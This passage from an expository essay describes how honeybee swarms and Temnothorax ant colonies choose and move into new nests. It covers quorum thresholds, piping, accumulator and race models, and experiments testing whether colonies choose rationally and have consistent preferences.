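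The researchers placed two 27-litre boxes 250 metres from the swarm, in different directions. Each box had a glass wall that faced into a dark hut, where an observer counted the bees inside the box and at its entrance every five minutes. Microphones in the swarm picked up any piping, and a camera recorded the dances.

Swarm 4 provided the clearest evidence that near-unanimous dancing was not enough to start the piping or keep it going. Its scouts visited only one of the boxes, and nearly all the dancing was for that box from the start. Yet piping didn't begin until almost an hour after the dancing did, when about 20 bees were at the box. It stopped when their number fell and started again when it recovered. This happened twice before the number grew to about 35 and the swarm took off.

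Piping could begin without agreement among the dancers. On its first day, swarm 3 twice began piping while its dances were split almost evenly between the boxes. In all four swarms, piping began only when at least 10 to 15 bees were at one of the boxes.

That was still a correlation, and Seeley and Visscher called for an experiment that changed the size of the crowd without changing the rest of the process. In the test that followed, each of four swarms had a single box in one trial and five identical boxes close together in another. The scouts spread out among the five boxes, so a crowd took longer to form at any one of them, and piping and take-off both came much later than with one box. Because the five boxes stood at practically the same place, this delay is hard to explain if scouts respond only to the total support for a location.

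Seeley and Visscher thought a scout might judge the size of the crowd by sight or by touch. The light near the entrance of a cavity is about 1 to 2 lux, just enough for a bee to see well. Touch could also work, because scouts at a site with several visitors keep bumping into each other, and some make excited, buzzing runs.

The quorum matters to whether a swarm has a belief-like state. In the sceptic's footrace, nobody needs to keep track of the positions, whereas scouts change what they do when enough bees are at a site. The crowd at the box therefore guides the swarm's action as well as reflecting the scouts' reports. But each scout responds to the crowd at her own box and doesn't need to know how many bees are at the other one.

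Swarm 3 failed in its first attempt to move. On its second day, at least 10 to 20 bees had gathered at each box by the time piping was under way. In the last 20 minutes before take-off, scouts made 2,824 waggle runs for one box and 360 for the other. The observers released the queen to see whether the swarm could complete the move. After take-off, the cloud of bees split around a building, and the larger part flew about 40 metres before stopping. Roughly half the bees soon resettled where they had started. About an hour after the first attempt, with far more scouts now at the favoured box, the swarm took off again and reached it.

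Despite this danger, the bees don't wait for a consensus. Seeley and Visscher suggest that waiting would be slow and laborious. A scout would have to walk over the swarm sampling dances, and a single scout that kept dancing for a poor site could delay the whole swarm. A quorum requires only a count of the scouts at one site. It also gives some protection against error, because several scouts must visit a site and keep returning before piping begins. Most swarms are nearly unanimous by take-off anyway.

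### From quorum to flight

When a scout finds a quorum at her site, she starts piping on her next return to the swarm, according to *Moving without a purpose*. Rittschof and Seeley (2008) describe her burrowing in among the resting bees and pressing her thorax against one after another while vibrating her flight muscles. The bees respond by warming their own flight muscles to at least 35°C, the temperature they need to fly. Piping begins about an hour before take-off. About ten minutes before the swarm leaves, the scouts add a second signal that triggers the warmed bees to fly.

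For most of this time, the swarm can still call off the move. Swarm 3 fell silent twice on its first afternoon as storm clouds darkened the sky, although plenty of bees remained at the box and the dancing for it continued. Swarm 4 fell silent when the number of bees at the box dropped. In the final stage, however, such a drop no longer stops the preparations, and swarms take off even though the number of scouts at the chosen site usually falls sharply just beforehand.

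Piping causes thousands of bees that have never seen the site to warm up. They are responding to scouts vibrating against them, and they don't need to know which site won or why.

### How far the likeness to a brain goes

Neuroscientists explain many simple choices with accumulator models. Each option has its own group of neurons, whose activity rises as evidence for that option comes in. The first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. In Usher and McClelland's 2001 version, activity also leaks away over time, and each group inhibits the others in proportion to its own activity.

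Much of the evidence about brains comes from studies of monkeys choosing where to move their eyes. *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee* finds a "remarkable consistency" between these studies and those of house-hunting swarms. Some of the parallels rest on observations of bees, but others appear only in the equations.

| Feature of accumulator models | Counterpart in a swarm | Evidence from swarms |
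|---|---|---|
| A separate group gathers support for each option | Scouts visiting and dancing for each site | Counts at nest boxes and films of dances |
| Support leaks away | Scouts dance less and then stop | Records of marked scouts |
| Groups inhibit one another | Stop signals to rival dancers | Observed on two swarms with identical boxes |
| A threshold ends the choice | A quorum at one site | Delayed take-off with five boxes |
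| Deadlock depends on how good the options are | Waiting when both sites are poor | Model only |
| Weber's law | A just-noticeable difference between sites | Model only |

The results in the last row are predictions about swarms, not measurements of them. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* treats the whole colony as the subject of a psychological test, with site quality as the stimulus, but the colony it tests is a set of equations closely related to those above.

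In 2009, Marshall and colleagues compared a swarm's choice with the drift-diffusion model, the benchmark among models of choice. The model keeps a running total of the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other, and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. For a given error rate, no other procedure is faster on average. They showed that a swarm could come close to this ideal if scouts for one site directly converted scouts for the other.

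The stop-signal findings count against the version in which scouts convert directly from one site to another, because a scout that stops dancing usually becomes uncommitted again. In Seeley's earlier records, most scouts that gave up on a losing site had not yet followed a dance for another. Direct conversion also has a theoretical weakness. If scouts have even a slight tendency to abandon sites on their own, two equal sites end in a permanent tie. Pais and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the stop-signal experiment, found that their own model trades speed against accuracy much as drift-diffusion does but isn't optimal under the conditions they tried.

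A swarm may have little to gain from being optimal in that sense. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* points out that the standard drift-diffusion model uses only the difference in quality between two options, not how good they are. It treats two equally excellent cavities the same as two equally dreadful ones, since in both cases its only input is noise. But a colony has to live in whatever it chooses. Taking longer to find the slightly better of two excellent cavities brings little benefit, and if both are dreadful, the scouts should keep looking.

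## How an ant colony selects a nest and moves into it

Like a swarm, a *Temnothorax* colony has to choose a new home and move into it, but it does so with a hundred or so workers, on foot and often in an emergency. Its scouts can't dance to tell nestmates where a site is, so they have to take them there, at first by leading them and later by carrying them.

### From the broken nest to the new one

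When a nest breaks open, most of the colony waits with the queen and the brood while scouts search the area. A scout that finds a cavity goes in and assesses its floor area, ceiling height, entrance size and darkness. The ants strongly prefer dark nests, so experimenters can make a nest more or less attractive just by changing how much light its roof lets through.

In *An agent-based model of collective nest choice by the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, Pratt, Sumpter and colleagues (2005) describe a scout's graded commitment to a nest site. She assesses the site on her own, then leads other active ants there, and only later brings the rest of the colony.

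A scout leads other ants to a site by tandem run, in which a single follower walks behind her all the way. According to *The influence of the few*, followers learn where the site is and later lead other ants to it. Tandem runs therefore create positive feedback, as waggle dances do, but they recruit only one ant at a time. A colony can also move without tandem runs. In the 44 emigrations described in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, the new nests were so close to the old one that scouts probably found them unaided, and there was less than one tandem run per move on average.

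Once a site holds a quorum of ants, scouts switch from leading tandem runs to social transport, in which they pick up nestmates and brood and carry them to the site. Stephen Pratt and his colleagues studied this switch in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* (2002), which uses the species' former name, *Leptothorax albipennis*. Transport moved ants about three times as fast as tandem runs. In any one move, only a third of the workers recruited nestmates. At that rate, about 50 workers would organise the move of a colony of 150, a much larger share than the 5% or so of bees that scout for a swarm.

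The whole move can be quick, taking colonies in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* about 68 minutes on average.

### Why scouts seem to hesitate

A scout that finds a good nest tends to start recruiting sooner than one that finds a poor nest. In *Individual and collective decision-making during nest site selection*, Mallon, Pratt and Franks offered colonies one new nest at a time and timed the delay before recruitment. It was significantly longer for the poor nest in four of their six colonies. This difference suggested how a colony could choose without any ant comparing nests. If ants at a poor nest wait longer to recruit, ants at a good one get a head start, and recruitment then widens their lead.

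Robinson and colleagues found two problems with this explanation. The delays no longer differed measurably when colonies had both nests to choose from. Colonies could also choose a good nest 120 centimetres away over a poor one 30 centimetres away, although the longer journey should have used up any head start.

They explained the delays instead by their threshold rule, in which each ant has a fixed standard, *a*. When she enters a nest of quality *b*, she judges that quality with some error, *ε*. If *b* + *ε* is greater than *a*, she accepts the nest and recruits other ants to it. Otherwise she forgets the nest and keeps searching.

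In the simulations, the ants' standards averaged 5 and their errors averaged 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The poor nest had a quality of 4 and the good one 6. With these numbers, an ant's chance of accepting a nest on a given visit averages 24% for the poor nest and 76% for the good one.

The rule makes ants look hesitant when they are only searching. Suppose every visit is an independent draw at those average rates. With only one new nest to visit, an ant makes an average of 0.3 further visits before accepting a good nest and 3.2 before accepting a poor one. The difference is much smaller when both nests are available and she is equally likely to enter either on each visit. Ants that first enter the good nest and end up accepting it make an average of 0.4 further visits to either nest before they do so. Ants that first enter the poor nest and end up accepting it make an average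 of 0.9. The difference shrinks because an ant that rejects the poor nest will usually accept the good one before she has made many more visits.

The rule can also make ants appear to compare nests. In an earlier experiment with two nests at equal distances, 79% of the active ants visited both, and 92% of those that switched between the nests recruited to the good one. The figures were similar for simulated ants with no memory of other nests, at 85% and 98%.

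### Following tagged ants

To test the rule on real ants, Robinson and colleagues put radio tags on 752 workers from six colonies. Each colony could choose between one good nest and two poor ones, all equally far from the old nest. An ant that had visited the good nest and then a poor one could compare them. She should have tended to return to the good nest if she did, but been just as likely to go on to the other poor nest if she had forgotten the good one.

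Only 20 ants made the necessary visits, since ants that found the good nest first tended to start recruiting. Eleven of the 20 returned to the good nest and nine went on to the third. The threshold rule predicts this result, but a sample of 20 ants is a weak test. Even if ants returned to the good nest 70% of the time, a sample of 20 would include 11 or fewer returns about one time in nine.

Thirteen tagged ants began leading tandem runs. The eight that found the good nest first had typically visited no other nest by then, while the five that started at a poor nest had typically visited two. This counts against the idea that ants sample several nests and then return to the best. The delay before recruiting averaged 20 minutes for the good nest and 28 for the poor ones, but with so few ants the difference could easily be due to chance.

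In the later experiment with automatic doors, Robinson and colleagues looked at ants that had visited the poor nest and were then shut out of the good one. These ants made an average of 4.3 further visits to the nest entrances after each attempt, compared with 2.3 for ants that could go in. An ant that had rejected the poor nest and was still looking for an acceptable home would behave this way.

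The same experiment gives some reason to think that ants differ in their standards. Of 38 ants active enough to have switched nests in both of their colony's moves, 11 switched, or tried to, in the first move. Six of those 11 did so again in the second move, compared with five of the other 27. General activity did not explain the difference, so some ants may have lastingly high standards. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes further support from O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, who measured how long each worker stays in a potential nest and found that workers appear to differ in their standards. However, in 2014 Robinson and colleagues called the spread of thresholds a hypothesis.

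### What the threshold rule leaves unexplained

A rival rule, sequential comparison, fits most of these observations about as well. Under this rule, an ant remembers the nests she has seen and adjusts her standard accordingly. When Robinson and colleagues simulated it, the recruitment delays were almost indistinguishable from those under the fixed threshold. They prefer the fixed threshold because it requires less of the ant, which is a sensible reason to start with it but not evidence that ants forget the nests they have seen.

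Nobody has measured the thresholds directly. The values in the simulations are arbitrary, so the model's ability to reproduce the pattern of the results is not evidence that those values are right. The model also stops when an ant accepts a nest, so it leaves out recruitment. Every ant in the model eventually commits to a nest and so has a recruitment delay, whereas many active ants in a real colony never lead a tandem run.

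Another difficulty is that a lone worker can compare two nests that are very close together, which an ant with a fixed threshold and no memory could not do. Perhaps ants can compare nests but seldom do so in an emergency. Colonies sometimes leave an intact nest for a better one, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that comparison could matter more then, when the ants have time.

### How yes-or-no ants can grade nests

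If thresholds do vary, a colony can respond to fine differences in quality even though each ant only accepts or rejects. If we add a nest of quality 7 to the model, an ant with a threshold of 5 will usually accept both this nest and the one of quality 6, without ranking one above the other. But the average chance of acceptance across the colony is 92% for the better nest and 76% for the other, so the better nest gains supporters faster.

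Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, report this mechanism in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. Colonies preferred the better of two options, and their workers had different response thresholds. They compare the colony to a brain, in which each neuron, like each worker, can only respond or not respond.

Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015), in *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, modelled a colony with just two kinds of ant. Choosy ants accept only the good nest, and the rest accept either. Equal numbers of scouts start at each site, and ants that accept a site then recruit others to it. In a colony large enough for chance to average out, the good site always has more ants than the poor one, so it reaches any quorum first. In a colony of 100 ants, the poor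 site can get ahead by chance, and the size of the quorum then matters a good deal.

### The quorum response

A scout seems to gauge the population of a new nest by how often she meets nestmates inside it. In a large nest, where ants meet less often, scouts switch to carrying nestmates at a higher population than in a small one.

*Quorum responses and consensus decision making* (2009) defines a quorum response as a sharply nonlinear one. The chance that an animal does something rises steeply, and not in simple proportion, with the number of others already doing it. For an ant about to recruit, the chance that she carries a nestmate instead of leading a tandem run can be written as

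*P* = *n*ᵏ / (*n*ᵏ + *T*ᵏ)

where *n* is the number of ants at the site, *T* is the threshold at which she is equally likely to do either, and *k* is the steepness of the response. With *T* = 10, the formula gives these chances:

| Ants at the site | Gentle response (*k* = 1) | Steep response (*k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
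| 15 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The values of *T* and *k* here are illustrative, not measured. With five ants, the steep response is 5⁴/(5⁴ + 10⁴) = 625/10,625, or about 0.06.

A steep response turns a small lead in numbers into a large lead in transport. The odds of carrying, *P*/(1 − *P*), equal (*n*/*T*)ᵏ. If *k* is 4 and one site has 12 ants while another has 8, the first has 1.5 times as many ants, but a scout there has about five times (1.5⁴) the odds of starting to carry. A slightly better nest, which gains ants slightly faster, can therefore start to receive most of the colony while the other site is still gaining ants by tandem run.

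The advantage disappears if both sites fill up. With 20 ants at one site and 30 at the other, the chances of transport are 0.94 and 0.99, so scouts carry nestmates to both and the colony splits. Scouts can also carry nestmates to a site with few ants. If the number at a site stayed at five, a scout that recruited ten times would have a 45% chance of carrying a nestmate at least once. The quorum mainly delays transport, which gives the better site time to gain more ants than the other.

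The quorum also guards against individual ants' mistakes. Suppose ten ants inspect each nest independently, with the average acceptance rates from the threshold model, and transport begins if at least five accept. The good nest reaches this quorum 98% of the time and the poor one 7%. Condorcet's theorem describes this effect.

A group of ants can also average a nest's quality over time. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* compares a steady, mediocre nest with nests that alternated between good and poor. Ants gathered more slowly in the changing nest than in the mediocre one when the changing nest was good a quarter of the time, and faster when it was good half the time. They also gathered faster when it was good three quarters of the time, but that difference was not significant. Presumably ants that arrived while the nest was good were more likely to accept it,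 in which case no ant had to keep track of the changes.

### Speed against accuracy

A colony exposed to danger may do better to take a mediocre nest now than a good one later. In *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003) found that colonies chose faster and were less discriminating in harsh conditions than in benign ones. The colonies had discovered all the available nests before they began to move, so Franks and colleagues call their bad choices errors of judgement rather than omission.

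The ants lower their quorum under such conditions. In the example with ten inspectors at each nest, cutting the number of acceptances required from five to two raises the poor nest's chance of passing from 7% to 73%. The good nest passes almost every time under either quorum, so the main drawback of the faster decision is that the poor nest often passes too.

Lowering the quorum also has a practical drawback. Franks, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues (2008), in *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants*, distinguish reaching a decision from acting on it. If a colony decides based on a few ants, those few may be the only ones that know the way, and they then have to do the carrying.

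Pratt and Sumpter (2006), in *A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making*, argue that ants use the same basic procedure in an emergency and in a leisurely move out of an intact nest. Besides adjusting the quorum, scouts change how readily they search for sites and how readily they accept them, which shifts the colony's emphasis between speed and accuracy.

However, the acorn-ant colonies chose more accurately without taking longer when the nests differed in more attributes, especially when they differed in brightness. The trade-off between speed and accuracy applies to a given pair of nests, so a colony can choose more accurately without slowing down if the nests are easier to tell apart.

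A colony can also split if it chooses in haste. When many scouts quickly find two sites, both may reach a quorum before the colony settles on one. The automatic doors in the 2014 experiment probably made the splitting worse, because they kept the follower in a tandem run waiting for seven seconds after her leader went in. When the nests were far apart, 12 of 14 followers still entered the nest their leader had brought them to, but only 3 of 10 did when the nests were close together, and most of the others wandered into the wrong one. The splits in that experiment may therefore be poor evidence of how ants judge nests.

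### What happens to the quorum in a smaller colony

*Colony size affects collective decision-making in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (2006) reports that when experimenters split colonies to make them smaller, the reduced colonies lowered their quorum in proportion to their size. For example, if a full colony had needed 16 ants at a site, half of it would have needed about eight. Having fewer workers affected how fast colonies found new nests but not how long they took to reach a quorum or complete the move.

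This suggests that ants respond to the population of the new nest relative to that of the old one. Scouts go back and forth between the two, so they could plausibly sense both. But among colonies that already differed in size when the researchers collected them, the quorum was unrelated to colony size, so it was a smaller fraction of the larger colonies. A rule such as "switch at 10% of the colony" cannot explain both results. Ants may adjust to the size of their colony over time, or large and small colonies may differ in some other way that affects the quorum.

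### Bringing a divided colony back together

A colony that ends up in two nests can still reunite. In *Symmetry breaking and pivotal individuals during the reunification of ant colonies*, Doering and Pratt divided colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* evenly between two nests and left them for 12 to 15 hours. In half of the 64 trials, the nests were identical and neither held the queen. In the other half, one nest held the queen, and in some of these trials it was also the better nest. Colonies reunited in 18 of the 32 trials in each group, so they did not need an obvious difference between the nests to settle on one.

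Nest quality had more effect. When both nests were poor, 14 of 16 divided colonies reunited, compared with 4 of 16 when both were mediocre. In Pais and colleagues' bee model, by contrast, deadlock is harder to break between poor sites than between good ones. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because ants already living in a nest are deciding whether to leave it, and they have more reason to leave a poor one.

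Doering and Pratt then gave every worker a unique pattern of paint dots and filmed the reunions. When one nest was better, an average of only 3.4 ants did all the carrying, and the ant that started the carrying made about 64% of the trips. She nearly always came from the better nest. Once, the ant that started began carrying nestmates into the worse nest, and three others joined her. After about 90 minutes, one of the three reversed direction, the rest stopped, and two more ants helped reunite the colony in the better nest.

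When the nests were identical, the ant that started the carrying did not play such a large role, and she was as likely to come from the losing nest as from the winning one. Many carriers also stopped carrying partway through. Doering and Pratt suggest that stopping may help prevent deadlock, much as a bee's fading urge to dance keeps support for a site from lasting indefinitely.

Carriers often led tandem runs on their way back to fetch the next nestmate. These reverse tandem runs, from the favoured nest to the other, also occur in ordinary moves once transport has begun. *Decision making by small and large house-hunting ant colonies* (2006) suggests they may help large colonies reunite after a split, and other biologists have thought that the runs recruit extra carriers. But few of the followers that Doering and Pratt filmed joined in the carrying, so the purpose of these runs remains unclear.

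### Where the ants differ from the bees

Ants and bees both use independent inspection, positive feedback and a quorum, but a bee reports more detail about a site than an ant does. A bee dances longer for a better site, while an ant that has accepted a nest does not recruit faster or longer if the nest is very good. In ants, nest quality mostly affects how many scouts recruit to the nest. Robinson and colleagues suggest that bees may have fewer sites to choose from, so a scout would take a risk by rejecting a usable one outright.

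There is no clear evidence that *Temnothorax* scouts give stop signals, so we can't assume that ants overcome a rival site the way bees do. Ants can weaken a rival site more directly by moving nestmates from it to another occupied nest, which lowers the count at the first and raises it at the second. But they do this late in the process, whereas bees use stop signals to silence dancers for rival sites while the choice is still open.

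The two insects also differ in whether they keep checking the quorum after acting on it. Honeybee scouts stop piping if the crowd at their box shrinks, at least until the final stage before take-off. Ants that have begun transport shorten their visits to the new nest by about two minutes and no longer seem to check how many nestmates are there. When experimenters emptied the site at that point, the ants went on carrying nestmates to it. If a scout's count of the ants at a site is part of a belief-like state, she seems to stop updating it once she picks up her first nestmate, and can then act on a count that has become badly wrong.

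## Whether a colony has preferences of its own

Economists infer preferences from choices only when the choices are consistent. If a colony took the darker of two nests on Monday and the brighter one on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, an observer would have no reason to say that it preferred either. Stephen Pratt and his colleagues have tested whether ant colonies and single ants choose consistently.

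### What consistency requires

Consistent preferences are transitive, so a chooser that prefers nest A to nest B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. Animals' choices vary from one trial to the next, so researchers often use a weaker version, in which an animal that chooses A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, should also choose A over C more than half the time.

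A chooser can follow a definite rule and still fail this test. Suppose it takes the nest with the smaller entrance unless that nest is much brighter than the other, in which case it takes the darker one. Nest P is dark with a large entrance, R is bright with a small one, and Q is halfway between them in both respects. The chooser takes Q over P and R over Q, because those differences in brightness are modest. But it takes P over R, because R is much brighter, so no ranking of the three nests fits its choices.

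The ranking of two options should also stay the same when an irrelevant third appears. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) write that a rational animal values each option on its own merits, not by comparison with the others. An extra option should therefore never make an existing one more popular. A stricter consequence is that the new option should take support from the others in proportion to their popularity. If 60 colonies in 100 choose A and 40 choose B, and a third nest then attracts 10 of them, the remaining 90 should split 54 to 36.

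### A third nest that should not matter

People often fail the second test. When choosing between two options with different strengths, they tend to favour one more if they are also shown a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. Edwards and Pratt tried this on colonies of the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, using a choice between a darker nest and one with a smaller, more defensible entrance. An online forum thread, *Contradictory in studies about ants*, quotes their paper's measurements of the decoys.

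| Nest | Light inside | Entrance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 lux | Larger than B's |
| B | Brighter than A | 1.6 mm |
| Decoy resembling A | 40 lux | 9.5 mm, larger than A's |
| Decoy resembling B | 300 lux, brighter than B | 1.6 mm |

Without a decoy, the 26 colonies split roughly equally between nests A and B, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. Neither decoy had any effect. Pratt had expected the colonies to choose irrationally, and suggested that they didn't because each ant typically knows of only one nest and so cannot make the misleading comparison with a decoy.

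A sample of 26 colonies is too small to rule out a modest effect. If a decoy raised B's true share from 50% to 60%, the sample would still split evenly or favour A about one time in five. An even split could also mean either that every colony is indifferent between A and B, or that half firmly prefer darkness and half a small entrance. Only testing the same colonies repeatedly could distinguish these explanations.

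In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave a difficult choice of this kind to whole colonies and to ants isolated from their colonies. The lone ants switched their preference between the two main nests depending on their experience of an unattractive decoy, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without it.

Pooling many judgements could not have made the colony less biased than single ants. Pooling cancels errors that point in different directions, as in Condorcet's theorem, but a decoy biases every ant towards the same nest. Suppose it raises each ant's chance of choosing nest A from 50% to 65%. A majority of 11 such ants would then choose A about 85% of the time, so the group would be more biased than its members. Something about the colony must have kept most of its ants from becoming biased, which fits Pratt's suggestion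 that they see too few nests to be misled.

### Two nests or eight

The same explanation predicts that colonies should cope well with many options. Sasaki and Pratt (2012) tested this with the rock-dwelling species *T. rugatulus* in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*. They offered either one good nest and one poor one, or four of each.

Lone ants choosing between two nests mostly picked the good one. With eight nests, they ended up in a good one only 50% of the time, no better than chance, as Science News reports. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests, while lone ants visited more before deciding.

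Psychologists call this decline in the quality of decisions choice overload. It counts against the idea that a lone ant simply accepts or rejects each nest by a fixed standard. Half of the nests were good in both conditions, so such an ant should have done equally well in both. The lone ants were evidently doing something more demanding, which they did badly when they had too much to keep track of.

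### Tug-of-war or race

The time a chooser takes gives another clue to how it chooses. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, compared two models that biologists had developed for vertebrates. In a tug-of-war, as in the drift-diffusion model, the chooser acts when the evidence for one option is far enough ahead of the evidence for the other. Comparing takes time, so choosing between two options should take longer than accepting one. In a race, evidence for each option builds up separately, and the chooser acts as soon as either total reaches a threshold. Adding a second option should shorten the wait, because either total could reach the threshold early. Starlings choosing between food sources fit the race model.

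Suppose a colony takes 100 minutes on average to settle in a good nest and 200 minutes to settle in a poor one, when each is the only nest available. Assume also that the two waiting times are independent and exponential, so the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes. The rates are then 1/100 and 1/200 per minute. In a race, with both nests available, the rates add up to 3/200 per minute, so the colony settles in one of the nests after an average of 200/3, or about 67, minutes. The probability that it settles in the good nest is (1/100)/(3/200), or two-thirds.

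Colonies that end up in the poor nest also take 67 minutes on average, because they are the ones in which the poor nest happened to be quick. Their wait falls by two thirds, from 200 minutes, while the wait for the good nest falls by only a third. A race therefore predicts a larger time saving for the worse option.

Sasaki and colleagues tested 90 colonies and 92 single workers of *T. rugatulus* once each. The good nest had an entrance 2 mm wide, and the poor nest had one 5.5 mm wide. A lone ant had to move three brood items from a nest whose roof the experimenters had removed. Timing stopped when the last brood item reached the new nest.

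| Time with two nests, compared with one | Tug-of-war predicts | Race predicts | Lone ants | Colonies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | Longer | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| Poor nest chosen | Longer | Much shorter | No clear difference | Shorter |
| Good nest chosen | Longer | Slightly shorter | Longer | No clear difference |

The tug-of-war model fits the lone ants better and the race model fits the colonies better, though neither fits perfectly. The result for lone ants is more secure, because the ants with a choice of two nests were slower when they should have been faster. Two nests should be easier to find than one, and most of these ants took the good nest, which lone ants tend to accept sooner.

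The colonies' overall time saving is less impressive. Colonies move into good nests faster, and about four in five of those with a choice took the good nest, whereas the single-nest average mixes colonies offered a good nest with colonies offered a poor one. So the average time would have been lower for colonies with a choice anyway. Comparing colonies that took the poor nest avoids this problem, but only seven or eight of those with a choice did.

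When two options are nearly equal, little depends on which one is chosen, so a sensible chooser should decide quickly. People tend to take longer instead. A related experiment in *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (Sasaki, Stott and Pratt, 2019) found that lone ants also took longer to move when the two nests were similar, while colonies took less time. Colonies could speed up in this way without anything in them weighing up what is at stake. In the example, if the poor nest improves until its mean is 110 minutes, the mean time to the first finish drops from 67 minutes to 52.

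A race would also explain why colonies resist decoys and overload. If we add a third nest to the example, with a mean of 400 minutes, the three nests win 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. The good nest still wins twice as often as the poor one. With four good nests and four poor ones, a good nest wins two times in three. A race would also make the colony's preferences transitive, since in any pair the nest with the shorter mean wins more than half the time.

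### Whether a race is a comparison

Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, writes that colonies "actively compare options". He bases this on the finding that they reject a mediocre nest when a good one is available but accept the same design when the alternative is worse. But the race produces the same pattern. A nest that takes 200 minutes on average usually loses to one that takes 100 and usually beats one that takes 400, even though its own progress is the same in both cases.

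Whether that counts as comparing depends on how strictly one defines the word. In a tug-of-war, one quantity represents how the options stand relative to each other, and other parts of the system could use it before the contest is over. A pure race has no such quantity and only guarantees that the outcome depends on which option is better. Robinson and colleagues use the word in both senses in their 2014 paper. They remark that colonies' immunity to irrationality and overload seems to indicate that comparison plays no role in collective decisions, but they end by saying that the colony does compare options.

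The looser sense is enough for a preference. A person who always buys the first acceptable flat she sees, and whose standards usually lead her to a quiet one, may well prefer quiet flats even if she has never compared two. The stricter sense matters more for belief, because a colony can believe that one nest is better than another only if something carries that information.

In real colonies, the nests draw on the same limited supply of ants, and carriers can empty one nest into another, so the choice is not purely a race between nests. A large head start does not decide the outcome either. In an experiment that the University of Bristol describes, colonies chose a good nest over a poor one even though the good nest was nine times further away.

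Ants may also inhibit support for rival nests. Scouts of *T. albipennis* sometimes mark a poor nest, which makes the colony less likely to choose it later, and a *T. rugatulus* scout disturbed in a possible nest releases a pheromone that makes the site less attractive. Sasaki and colleagues note that inhibition between supporters of different nests could slow a colony's decision when it has two options. They saw no such slowing, but they think it is too early to rule out inhibition among the ants. Honeybee scouts do inhibit one another, so there is a stronger case that a swarm compares its options in the strict sense than that an ant colony does.

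### What a colony trades against what

To extend a colony's ranking to nests it has not met before, an observer has to know how much each feature matters to the colony. In 2003, Nigel Franks and colleagues tested house-hunting ants with nests that differed in several attributes. They found that darkness mattered most, then cavity height, then entrance width. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes the strategy they proposed as weighted and additive, meaning that each attribute contributes to a nest's total, and some contribute more than others. With illustrative weights of 5 for dark, 2 for tall and 1 for narrow, a dark, low nest with a wide entrance scores 5 and beats a bright, tall, narrow one, which scores 3. Any chooser that gives each nest a fixed total and picks the highest will have transitive preferences.

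*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan and colleagues, January 2026) shows how hard it is to infer such weights from behaviour. Each of ten small colonies, with 14 to 35 workers, was offered six pairs of nests in random order.

| Expected favourite | Alternative | What the colonies did |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, short, narrow | Dark, short, wide | Showed no clear preference for the favourite |
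| Dark, tall, wide | Dark, short, wide | Leaned towards the alternative |
| Dark, tall, wide | Bright, short, wide | Almost always chose the favourite |
| Bright, tall, wide | Bright, short, narrow | Chose the alternative every time, but only half of them moved |
| Dark, short, wide | Bright, tall, narrow | Mostly chose the favourite |
| Dark, short, narrow | Bright, tall, wide | Almost always chose the favourite |

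Brightness clearly dominated. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because ants can dig out a cavity or narrow its entrance after moving in, but can't darken its walls. Accuracy rose with the number of attributes that differed, but this effect is hard to separate from that of brightness. Brightness differed in neither of the pairs with one difference, one of the two pairs with two, and both pairs with three.

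The colonies' lean towards low ceilings was the opposite of what Chan and colleagues had expected from earlier work, and it may not concern ceilings at all. To keep the volume constant, they gave the low nests twice the floor area of the tall ones, and the tall nests also had a larger opening for the same width of entrance. The colonies could have been choosing more floor space or a smaller opening. An observer who recorded that they prefer low ceilings would predict these six choices well but might be badly wrong about the next nest.

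The study also could not have detected intransitive preferences in the colonies. It did not compare any three nests in all three possible pairings, so any results would have been compatible with a ranking.

Darkness also seems to matter more to a colony of *T. rugatulus* than its queen's location. A colony split between two identical nests reunites in the one with the queen, but Doering and Pratt (2019) report that if the other nest is dimmer, the colony reliably reunites there instead. This result would occur if the colony gave darkness a heavy weight, but also if it compared brightness first and used the queen's location only to break a tie. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to make the difference in brightness very small and see whether the colony then reunited in the queen's nest.

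The weight a colony gives to each feature of a nest can also change with experience. Sasaki and Pratt had colonies choose between a nest with a small entrance and one with a dark interior, then gave them a series of choices in which only one of those features varied, and then repeated the first choice. Among the 26 colonies whose series varied entrance size, the number choosing the small entrance rose from 10 to 17, according to Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*. Among the 28 whose series varied light, the number choosing the dark nest rose from 16 to 19, according to LabOnline's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting* (2013). The second rise is small enough to be chance, but the first is substantial.

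Here a colony does choose differently on two occasions, but this should not count against its having a preference, because a feature that has recently distinguished good nests from bad deserves more attention. A set of stopwatches with fixed speeds would not adjust in this way. The experiment does not show where the lesson is stored. Individual workers may each have learned to care more about entrances, in which case the colony's priorities changed only because theirs did.

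### Where colonies might be inconsistent

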